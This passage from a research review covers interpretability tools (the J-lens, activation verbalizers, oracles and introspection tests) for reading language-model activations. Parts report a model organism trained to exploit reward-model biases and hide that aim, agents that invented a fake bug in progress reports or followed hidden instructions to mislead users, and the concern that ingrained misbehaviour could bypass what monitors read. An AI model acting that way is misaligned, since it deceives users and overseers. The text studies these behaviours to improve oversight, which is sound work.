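Here vᵢ is the direction for token i and aᵢ is its strength. The number of word directions, k, is usually set at 25 or lower, because beyond about that many, adding another word direction typically improved the fit no more than adding a random direction did. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

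At every layer they measured, this component explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. They also made vectors for single concepts, using much the same method as Lindsey used for concept injection. Typically only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance was inside the J-space.

Twenty-five active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared among the top 25 tokens anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. A list of animals brought up dozens of animal words, including some the model had not yet read, but these all belong to one category. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also suspect that counting output tokens inflates the figure, since several tokens may describe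 one object or scene. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory behind the term "global workspace", a small shared channel that makes information available to many processes. They wrote their commentary after several exchanges with Lindsey, while the Anthropic study was still changing.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

If a model made little use of the J-space, the J-space's size would settle the dispute. To test whether a model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal before it can answer, and "spider" appeared in the J-lens list at the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

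They then exchanged the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions at every token and left the rest of the activation alone. If the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, with spider at 4 and ant at 0.5, the new activation is

h′ = h − 3.5 v_spider + 3.5 v_ant

The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

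Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" took effect earlier than swapping "8" for "6", by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the "spider" direction instead contained some of the direction for "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same layers.

Another test compared the J-space with everything outside it. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each representation in two and swapped the parts separately, on 90 questions:

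| What they swapped | Matching answer |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space held only about 10–15% of the representation's variance but had most of the effect. Even the part outside the J-space seems to have worked mainly by changing the J-space at later layers.

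Some of this advantage is built into the method. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so these directions were likely to have a large effect for their size. It is more surprising that the effect depends so much on the task.

### Tasks that don't need the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish or another language and swapped the language's name in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect when a French sentence interrupted it, so the swap had not erased its information about the passage's actual language.

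A similar split appeared with line lengths. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens list. Swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the list, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed "F" to "S".

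A model may still be able to put information outside the J-space into words. The model used the line length in all three tasks, but it put the number into a reportable form only when a question required it. An operator who reads the J-lens list during routine work could therefore miss a quantity that controls what the model does.

To test a wider range of abilities, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, across a band of layers. They spared any word that was among the ten most likely next words, so that they were not just preventing the model from giving its answer. With the widest band, the results on some of the 14 tasks were:

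| About as good as before | Worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding answers in a passage | Trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Summaries and translation |
| Judging whether sentences are acceptable | Analogies and simple ciphers |
| Picking the odd one out | Sonnets |

Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

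Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but the results are less clear-cut. The summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, yet trivia scores fell substantially. All the tasks in the left-hand column only required the model to choose between options or copy from a passage, so the difference may partly reflect the form of the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model still produced fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

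An operator most needs to know whether the J-space contains what a model conceals. It did in a model organism that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words in its J-space at the start of replies to ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim, nor in the logit lens's readout of the model with it. But this is one planted aim, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every plan a model carries out must pass through the J-space. If training reinforced a misaligned behaviour enough, it might become as automatic as breaking lines and bypass the J-space.

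### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for reports, then changing what it would say about a situation should change what it does there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model work on each, and cut it off at a random turn.
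2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. None of the training rewarded or corrected the model's work on the task itself.

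They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created a fake one, and the model had to write a progress report. In 100 other scenarios, hidden instructions told the model to mislead a user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another model graded the answers from 0 for openly disclosing the deception to 1 for fully taking part in it. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the tests after removing word directions related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", from both versions of the model:

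| | Original model | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Fake bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fake bugs, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The fake-bug results fit the prediction well. Training reduced dishonesty, and removing the directions undid almost all of the improvement without affecting the original model. The evidence from the hidden instructions is weaker. Removing the directions made both the original and trained models more deceptive, and the gap between them narrowed only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must therefore depend on something else, either other words in the J-space or changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

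### Concepts longer than one word

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The J-lens's list of tokens also doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders' legs or from a story about eight people running from a spider.

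The J-lens's lists are noisy and mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and some lists from later layers also make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing reportable or the J-lens fails to read what is there. The 10% figure therefore measures only what the J-lens can put into words, and the true share could be larger.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extended the method to phrases. One prompt asks Llama-3.1-8B for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first identify a black hole, but the J-lens list contains only "black", in eighth place. Concept Lens, the new method, has two stages. First, the model completes promising words from the list into phrases, using the original prompt as context. Then, to score a phrase such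 as "black hole", the researchers give the model an instruction to remember the phrase and an unrelated sentence about Paris being the capital of France. They average the activations on that sentence, subtract what is common to all phrases, and compare the result with the activation they want to read.

The researchers tested this on 2,400 prompts in each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The intended phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases on average, and in 54.5% with R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that reads early layers better. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore occurred because the phrase was missing from the first stage's candidates, and with better candidates, more of the same activations could be put into words.

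Swapping one phrase's direction for another's brought the answer that matched the new phrase into the model's top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with 2–5% for random directions. So the phrases describe something that affects the model's answers, not only the prompt. Gong and colleagues also point out that a model may answer without representing the intended phrase, in which case the lens isn't wrong to miss it.

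The phrases read from a model's internal state can include information missing from its answer. Given two puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory, Llama answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but the reading for the contradictory one included "contradiction between the statements".

Even a complete list of phrases might not explain how the model reached its answer. Dehaene and Naccache recall that Claude described carrying the 1 although it had added by another method. They suspect that the J-space has the same limitation, but say nobody has documented this well enough. The J-lens list for the sum above contained the results 21, 42 and 49, but that doesn't reveal how the model added 4 and 17.

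### An oracle that learned to leave out a word

Sometimes the information is in the activation and the instrument fails to put it into words. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied this with Taboo models. They used five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", and one base model, Qwen3-8B. An oracle trained on activations from a particular Taboo model might be expected to read that model best. It did worst. The figures are for Taboo models that had trained only on the game and that gave hints when asked:

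| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A Taboo model with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A Taboo model with the same word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word it was trained on. When a Taboo model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. This may be because the secret word left a trace in the training activations regardless of the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

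A linear probe on the oracle's own activations still identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, so the information had not disappeared. Bersia and Gaintseva found that removing the oracle's fine-tuning from only layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the right word more than removing it from any other range. The differences between oracles were smaller for Taboo models that refused to discuss the secret, and the effect may not extend to other base models. Still, the effect makes an oracle's failure to report something hard to interpret, especially if the operator trained the oracle on the model under investigation.

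Open NLAs also leave out a lot when a model solves a problem in a single pass, without writing any steps. Researchers gave Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B about 900 school competition problems, made them answer immediately, and had each model's NLA describe the activation just before the answer. One of the best descriptions came from Gemma's NLA, for a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2.

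Such cases were rare. The descriptions often contained irrelevant methods and numbers, and they gave a reasonably clear sign of the underlying mistake for only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers. Even the good descriptions might be confabulations, because an NLA that had recovered the problem and the answer could make up the steps between them. For Qwen, the NLA's reconstruction was often further from the activation than a single fixed vector used for every problem. Gemma and Llama got fewer than one in five of the problems right, so there may often have been no coherent steps to describe. These NLAs can sometimes reveal a model's unwritten steps, but an operator can't rely on them to do so.

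### Variance and importance

FVE and the J-space's share of an activation both measure variance, which depends on how much the numbers vary, not on how the model uses them. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, A with a variance of 9 and B with a variance of 1, and the model's answer depends only on B. A text that describes A perfectly and omits B would explain 90% of the variance, even though it leaves out everything the answer depends on. A perfect description of B alone would explain only 10%.

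An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance in a model's activations unexplained. If the J-space makes up less than 10% of those activations, the NLA could in principle miss all of it and still score 0.8. The rest of the activations also matter, because they let the model write Spanish and break lines in the right place. Sparse autoencoders leave variance unexplained too, and an operator can't tell from the amount alone what information is missing.

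A better measurement would ask how much of a behaviour survives when words are all that remains of an activation. Researchers could describe the activation, rebuild it from the description, put the rebuilt version back into the model, and calculate

R = (s_text − s_mean) / (s_full − s_mean)

where s_full is the model's normal score on a task, s_text is its score with the rebuilt activation, and s_mean is its score with an average activation. If these are 80%, 65% and 20%, R is 45/60, or 0.75. Tigges and colleagues used a similar calculation for descriptions of single neurons. A second model should paraphrase each description first, to remove any private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

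Researchers would need to measure R separately for each kind of behaviour, since the swap experiments suggest that a description of the J-space alone would score well on naming a language and badly on breaking lines. If R kept rising as verbalizers improved, the gaps would be faults in the verbalizers, like the oracle's blind spot. If R stayed well below 1 for some behaviour even as verbalizers improved, that would support Hewitt's view that existing words are inadequate, though it couldn't prove that no description exists. For operators, the most useful test would be on a model organism trained in some misbehaviour until it was automatic, because Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens might fail there.

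## Whether explanations come from the system's internals or from its input

Suppose a target model reads the question "What is the capital of France?" and an operator passes its activations to a verbalizer, which writes "Paris". The target may already have represented Paris, and the verbalizer may have read this from the activations, or the activations may have contained little more than the words of the question. The verbalizer is a language model too, so it could have recovered the question and answered it from its own training. The operator can't tell from the output which of these happened. If the target had learned that the capital is Lyon, a verbalizer that answered from its own training would still write "Paris", and the operator would draw the wrong conclusion about the target.

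Text that repeats the input can rebuild an activation well, so good reconstruction doesn't show whether an explanation comes from the system's internals or from its input. Researchers have to test this directly.

### A benchmark that needs no activations

Millicent Li (not the Li who trained models to explain their own computations) and colleagues ran such tests in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and each model served as both target and verbalizer. The questions came from a dataset used in earlier work on verbalizers. It covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For example, the verbalizer had to produce "dollar" from the target's activations on text about the United States.

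For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the same text and the same question in words, with no activations. An answer was correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. The average scores were:

| | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last despite generous scoring. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any resulting text contained the answer.

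Although the two tied overall for Llama, the trained verbalizer did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on which country a dish comes from (0.45 against 0.58). The verbalizer may still have used what the target knew, despite the tie. The target and the verbalizer were versions of the same model and knew the same facts, so the verbalizer would score about the same whether it read the target's answer or recovered the question and answered it alone.

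### Recovering the prompt

A verbalizer can answer from the input only if the activations still contain the input. Millicent Li and colleagues tested this by building an inverter, a model that reconstructs a text from the activations that text produced. They trained it on 8.8 million passages, using activations from layer 15 of Llama. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama that received no activations.

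When the inverter had the activations of every token, answers based on its text averaged 0.64 on the six kinds of fact, as good as the trained verbalizer. With the activation of only one token, they averaged about 0.3 using the better of two inverters. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, but about 0.1 when it was limited, like the inverter, to one layer and one attempt at an answer.

An inverter is unlikely to pass on anything that the target added to the input, because it was trained only to reproduce the input exactly. The activations therefore contained enough of the prompt to explain the verbalizer's success. Questions like these can show whether a target has discarded information about its input, but not whether it has added any of its own.

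### Facts that only one model has learned

The two routes lead to different answers only if the target and the verbalizer have different knowledge. Millicent Li and colleagues created this difference by inventing people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. In one version of the dataset, these attributes fit the person's name, so someone with a name common in one country probably comes from there. In a shuffled version, they reassigned the attributes at random, and in a fantasy version, they made up both the people and the attributes.

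They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, and confirmed that it had learned the fantasy facts. In later experiments they trained the verbalizer on the fantasy facts too, or trained only the verbalizer. The averages over the six attributes were:

| Facts | Model that learned them | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | Target | 0.33 | 0.23 |
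| Shuffled | Target | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy | Target | 0 | 0 |
| Fantasy | Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Fantasy | Verbalizer | 0.27 | 0.37 |

When the facts fit the name, a verbalizer can guess many of them from the name alone. Shuffling the facts made such guesses useless, and the scores collapsed. The verbalizers' answers about the shuffled people matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. The remaining 0.12 for Patchscopes is probably luck, since it gets many attempts and the number of popular sports and board games is limited.

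The most damaging result is in the last row, where the target had never learned the facts. A verbalizer that described only the target should have scored close to zero, but the verbalizers did about as well as when both models had learned the facts.

The zeros for fantasy facts are less telling, because a correct answer required the verbalizer to write a made-up word it had never seen. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, which has no prior knowledge of countries or food, on the target's activations. It scored only 0.18 to 0.38 on new people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. This difficulty might explain why a verbalizer would miss facts the target had learned, but it can't explain why one would report information the target had never learned.

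Verbalizers sometimes pass this kind of test. Karvonen's activation oracles sometimes named a Taboo model's secret word, although the word was in neither their training data nor the question. An oracle might still have guessed the word from hints in the conversation, but Blasi Núñez and colleagues often found the secret in an NLA's descriptions before the Taboo model had written anything. NLAs also helped automated auditors find a model's hidden motive without access to the training data that produced it. The evidence against verbalizers is therefore strongest for general knowledge, which the verbalizer can supply from its own training.

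### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Self-reports have the same problem, since a model that seems to report on its activations may be working from the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which they express in terms of mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another:

I(t; y) is low and I(h(t); y) is high

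Here t is the text, h(t) is the model's hidden states while reading it, and y is the label the model has to report. The text should reveal little about the label, but the hidden states should reveal a lot.

No ordinary text could meet this condition if we take it literally. The text determines a fixed network's hidden states, which determine the label, so anyone with the text and a copy of the network could work out the label. The condition makes sense for an observer who has the text but can't run the network.

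Singh and colleagues also require introspection to involve a second-order process, meaning a computation that takes another of the system's computations as its input. A model that judges whether a review is positive does so from its hidden states, but nobody calls this introspection. They argue that reporting some other property of the hidden states isn't introspection either, unless a separate process monitors them. In people, such a process can fail even when the one it monitors succeeds. For example, someone can answer a question correctly but badly misjudge how likely the answer is to be right.

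They then re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, modelled on biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or brain activity. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama short sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", or the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". For each sentence, they measured Llama's activation along a chosen direction and assigned one of two labels based on the result. After seeing labelled examples, Llama could predict the labels of new sentences. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the model monitors its own activations.

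In one version, the direction came from a probe for morally wrong conduct. The label then mostly indicates whether the conduct was wrong, which a model can infer from the examples without reading its own activations. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's "wrong" and "not wrong" training labels. The new probe still defines a direction, and the activations still determine each example's label, but that label no longer corresponds to anything in the sentence's meaning. Accuracy fell to about what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

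This control is harder to pass than it looks, because a direction learned from shuffled labels is arbitrary and the model may never use it. On the strict view that a representation must affect later computation, an unused direction isn't a representation. A model that can't report it might still report states that matter to its behaviour.

In another version, Ji-An and colleagues used the direction along which the activations varied most, which required no human labels. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the resulting labels from the word vectors that enter the network's first layer. These input-only classifiers usually did at least as well as the model.

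The same happened with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A prompt might contain false evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters measured how strongly the model's layers favoured "Paris" and "Rome", sorted each measurement into three groups, and had the model predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", without the false evidence:

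| What they predicted | Model | Model's own predictions | Input-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the true answer | Llama 3-70B | 46% | 50% |
| Strength of the true answer | Gemma 3-27B | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the false answer | Llama 3-70B | 54% | 55% |
| Strength of the false answer | Gemma 3-27B | 42% | 50% |

The classifier learned from 450 examples, whereas the models saw only 30. The comparison therefore proves only that the models could have relied on the input, perhaps because models retain facts about well-known places more firmly than facts about obscure ones.

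### When the prompt does the pushing

Concept injection avoids this problem. The text is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything, so nobody could detect an injection from the text alone. Singh and colleagues accept that the method meets the privileged-access condition by design, but they question what the model detects. Lindsey himself suggests that the mechanism may be an anomaly detector that responds when activations are unexpected for the context. If so, a strange enough prompt might also trigger it.

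They therefore added what they call the gaslight condition, in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept. The prompts contained sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about olives." In the two-way version of the test, a model could report either an injected thought or nothing unusual. With one wording of the instructions, the models reported an injection at these rates:

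| Model | Prompt-only trials | Real injections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.8% | 0% |

If prompt-only trials and real injections were equally common, and neither model ever reported an injection on ordinary trials, only 18% of Gemma's reports of an injection would be correct, compared with 52% of Llama's.

The two-way test is a little unfair, however, because neither answer is right for a prompt-only trial. Nothing was injected, but the prompt did push the model towards the concept, so "nothing unusual" is also false. Singh and colleagues therefore added prompt manipulation as a third option. Llama-3.1-70B, which had done well on the two-way test, now scored near chance. In one version it still called 17.3% of the prompt-only trials injections. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

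These failures are hard to interpret. A model could have identified a prompt-only trial by reading the manipulative sentences in the prompt. A model that fails on these trials may be struggling with the instructions, or it may be biased toward one option, a possibility Singh and colleagues acknowledge. In either case, the failure would reveal little about the model's access to its own states.

The injections also differed from Lindsey's in depth. Lindsey's worked best about two thirds of the way through Claude's layers, while injections into Llama-3.1-70B worked best at layer 2 of 80. Activations that early are still close to the input, so the injection may have affected later layers much as a change in the text would. Since Claude's activations aren't available outside Anthropic, nobody has run the three-way test on the models Lindsey studied.

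Singh and colleagues note that some prompts probably produce almost the same hidden states as an injection, so no model could tell the two apart every time. But the results show that an operator can't take a report of an injected thought as proof that someone has tampered with the activations.

### Noticing without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald distinguish a model's report that something is odd from its report of what that something is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only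 30 such trials, so its true rate of false reports could be almost 10%.

Qwen's wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even with "apple" excluded, the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models could partly read the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "ocean" for "river".

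The right guesses may not come from reading the concept either, because an injection also makes the concept's name more likely in whatever the model writes. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in three ways:

- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. It reported an injection about as often as before, but with injections at the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They measured how soon the guess appeared. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. This fits the idea that the injection takes time to overcome the default guess.
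- They changed the assistant's earlier reply from "Ok." to the injected word, such as "Bread." At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in its rate of detection was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%.

The changed reply is also relevant to the gaslight results. When the researchers put "Bread." in the text without injecting anything, neither model reported an injection, so an odd word in the conversation was not enough to cause a false report. However, one word is a much weaker influence than an instruction to think about olives constantly.

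Some of Qwen's apparent detections came from a general tendency to answer yes. With a strong injection at layer 30, it also answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts of its own, so some of the detection at that layer was real. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to answer yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection.

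The study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues is evidence on the other side. Qwen2.5's predictions depended on which concept the researchers had injected, which a general sense that something is wrong couldn't explain. But the researchers accept, and Lederman and Mahowald also argue, that traces of the concept may persist without the model recognising them.

Training can reduce the gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a fine-tuning study by Rivera and Africa in which models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts absent from their training, with no false positives. Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may teach a new skill for one task instead of bringing out a general ability. When a model reports that something is odd without this fine-tuning, an operator has some reason to investigate, but much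 less reason to believe the model's account of what it is.

### Useful reports without self-monitoring

Defenders of self-reports reply that concept injection meets the privileged-access condition. They also argue that the copies of Llama that Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues trained had only a single vector and no prompt to recover, yet they described the vector better than Qwen did.

Singh and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage to its similarity to the target, much as Belinda Li and colleagues do. This is a good reason not to call the advantage introspection, but it doesn't suggest that the copy's descriptions came from anywhere other than the vector. Where the descriptions came from matters more to an operator than whether the advantage is called introspection.

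An operator may not need a model's reports to come from a second-order process. A linear probe doesn't monitor anything, yet it is useful if its output follows the state it is meant to detect. Similarly, a model's report that a user seems to be Russian is useful if it changes whenever that internal state changes, whatever mechanism produces it. Such a process matters more to psychologists and philosophers who ask whether models have something like human self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues think no behavioural test could show that. They would want evidence from inside the network, such as an intervention that disrupts a model's reports about a task without affecting its performance on it. In their view, even the detection circuit that Macar and colleagues found could be an ordinary anomaly detector.

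This defence doesn't cover the gaslight results, because there the cause of the report makes a practical difference. If a deployed model reports an unusual preoccupation with olives, the operator needs to know whether someone has altered its activations, which calls for a security investigation, or a user has written a pushy prompt, which may call for nothing.

### Four controls

To show that an explanation comes from a system's internals, a study needs to rule out several alternatives. Each of these controls appears in at least one of the main studies:

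| Control | Alternative it tests | Studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only baseline | Anyone with the text could give the same explanation | Millicent Li and colleagues; Singh and colleagues; Bazzani and Mossing |
| Mismatched knowledge | The explainer is reporting what it knows itself | Millicent Li and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues, with secret words |
| Matched prompt manipulation | The report responds to anything unusual, including odd text | Singh and colleagues; in a weaker form, Lederman and Mahowald |
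| Different explainer | Another model could explain the system equally well | Belinda Li and colleagues; Binder and colleagues; Millicent Li and colleagues |

The strength of an input-only baseline depends on the model that reads the input. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen did better with an NLA's descriptions than with the original text, but Claude Opus 4.8's scores from the text alone suggest that Qwen had missed some of the information in it.

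A different explainer can fail for reasons unrelated to privileged access. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, where Llama had scored between 0.41 and 0.84. Ministral's text-only scores show that it had learned the facts, so it probably failed because it couldn't interpret the unfamiliar activations. A fair comparison would first align the two models' activations, as Belinda Li and colleagues did for their 70-billion-parameter explainer.

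Studies that find no effect should also state how large an effect they could have missed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports an upper limit on the size of the effect for concept injection, instead of the usual "no significant difference."

None of the studies in the table combines all four controls, but an experiment using the question about France could. Researchers would train the target to answer "Lyon" and leave the verbalizer unchanged. Someone who had only the question would answer "Paris", so a verbalizer that wrote "Lyon" must have got it from the target. The researchers would then give an untrained target a prompt stating that the capital is Lyon, and check whether the verbalizer's descriptions distinguish a model trained to give this answer from one that only has it in its prompt. Finally, a verbalizer built from another model, with its activations aligned to the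 target's, should also write "Lyon". If only a copy of the target could do so, the answer might depend on something the copy shares with the target as well as on the activation.

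## How explanations are checked against the system's behaviour

An explanation can come from a system's activations and still be wrong about what the system does. Researchers therefore compare it with something they can observe or control, such as the text the system processed, its behaviour after an intervention, or a trait they planted in it beforehand.

### Claims about the text

Claims about the target's input are the easiest to check, because anyone with the text can see whether they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the checkable claims in each explanation, judged whether the text supported them and rated how specific they were. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details such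 as names and quotations, and most false claims were on topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Claims that the NLA repeated across tokens were more likely to be true, as one would expect if the verbalizer makes up details more or less at random. The researchers ran it on the last ten tokens of each text. For each claim in the final token's explanation, they counted how many of the other nine explanations also contained it. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a true claim has a 40% chance of appearing in the explanation of any other token, compared with 10% for a false one. A claim that also appears at two other tokens is then true 94% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because neighbouring activations are similar and can lead the verbalizer into the same mistake.

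The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and had the reconstructor rebuild the activation from what was left. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim that was on topic harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average, but the results for individual texts were too noisy for an operator to use them to decide which claims to believe.

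In Dingeto's similar test, reconstruction depended on only about 2% of an NLA's specific claims, but the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a certain topic, the test recovered that topic only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the explanations barely lowered the reconstruction score, while masking their content words destroyed it, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the gist of the explanations.

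A reconstruction can depend on a false claim. In Dingeto's small models trained on template stories, some reconstructions depended on untrue wording that the verbalizer and reconstructor had come to use as a private code. Dingeto exposed these codes by swapping in a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered. The swap should also catch a code in which a topic, such as weddings, stands for something else, because the new reconstructor wouldn't have learned what the topic stood for.

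An explanation that passes all these checks describes the text correctly, but that is of little use to an operator who already has the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their results cover only claims about the input. Themes may be more reliable than details in claims about what the model intends, but nobody can check those claims against the passage.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

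To test a claim about what the model intends, researchers can edit the claim and steer the model with the difference, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit. At the line break after "grab it", the NLA for Opus 4.6 described a comic verse that would probably end with a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With AR standing for the reconstructor, the direction for steering was

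Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then changed the model's activation h, at that line break only, to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α is the strength. Suppose h is (6, 8), the original text gives (0.6, 0.8) and the edited text gives (0.9, 0.4). Then Δ is (0.3, −0.4), and dividing it by its length of 0.5 gives (0.6, −0.8). Since h has a length of 10, a strength of 0.5 adds (3, −4), which makes h′ (9, 4).

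Using the difference between the two vectors cancels any error the reconstructor makes with both texts. When the researchers instead replaced h with the vector rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier work had located the planning.

When steered at a strength of 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The explanation had therefore described something that influences the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the new vector might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it was planning.

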